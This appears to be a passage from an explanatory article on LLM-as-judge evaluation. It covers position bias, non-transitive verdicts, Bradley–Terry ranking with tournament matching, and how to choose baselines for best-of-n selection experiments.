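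Part of the inconsistency comes from position bias. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the order of the answers affected at least one of three related verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. For GPT-4 Turbo, judging both orders instead of one chosen at random reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44%. Some of these cases remained even on prompts where the order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more non-transitive verdicts, and allowing ties increased both.

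Overall win rates can also form a cycle when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose it ranks three systems in the order A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on another, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts. So a ranking that changes with the baseline does not prove that the judge is inconsistent.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs of models and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 95.0% to 96.4%. To reduce the number of verdicts needed, they also describe a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, each new model faces about five opponents instead of 19.

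### The natural baseline for best-of-n

Before recommending any anchor, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise researchers to check whether their research question already has an obvious baseline. For example, someone who has improved a training method should compare it with the existing method and not draw conclusions about other pairs from the results.

A natural baseline for best-of-n is the answer the user would have received without selection. For a service that samples at a temperature of 0.8, this is a random answer sampled at 0.8, and for one that uses greedy decoding, it is the greedy answer. Measuring what selection adds doesn't require an anchor model.

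When it isn't clear what users would otherwise receive, an experimenter can report win rates against both a random sample and the greedy answer. Adding the greedy baseline requires one more answer per prompt and one more verdict per selected answer. It would reveal cases like HumanEval, where greedy decoding achieved most of the gain over a random sample without any selection.

The natural baseline can be too weak for comparing large pools. In the ideal case, the best of 25 letters beats an ordinary letter 96.2% of the time and the best of 100 beats it 99.0% of the time, a difference of less than 3 points. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that an anchor should be close in ability to the systems under test. An experimenter could follow this advice by using the best of 25 fresh letters as the baseline. Another best-of-25 letter would beat it 50% of the time and a best-of-100 letter would beat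 it 80% of the time, a difference of 30 points.
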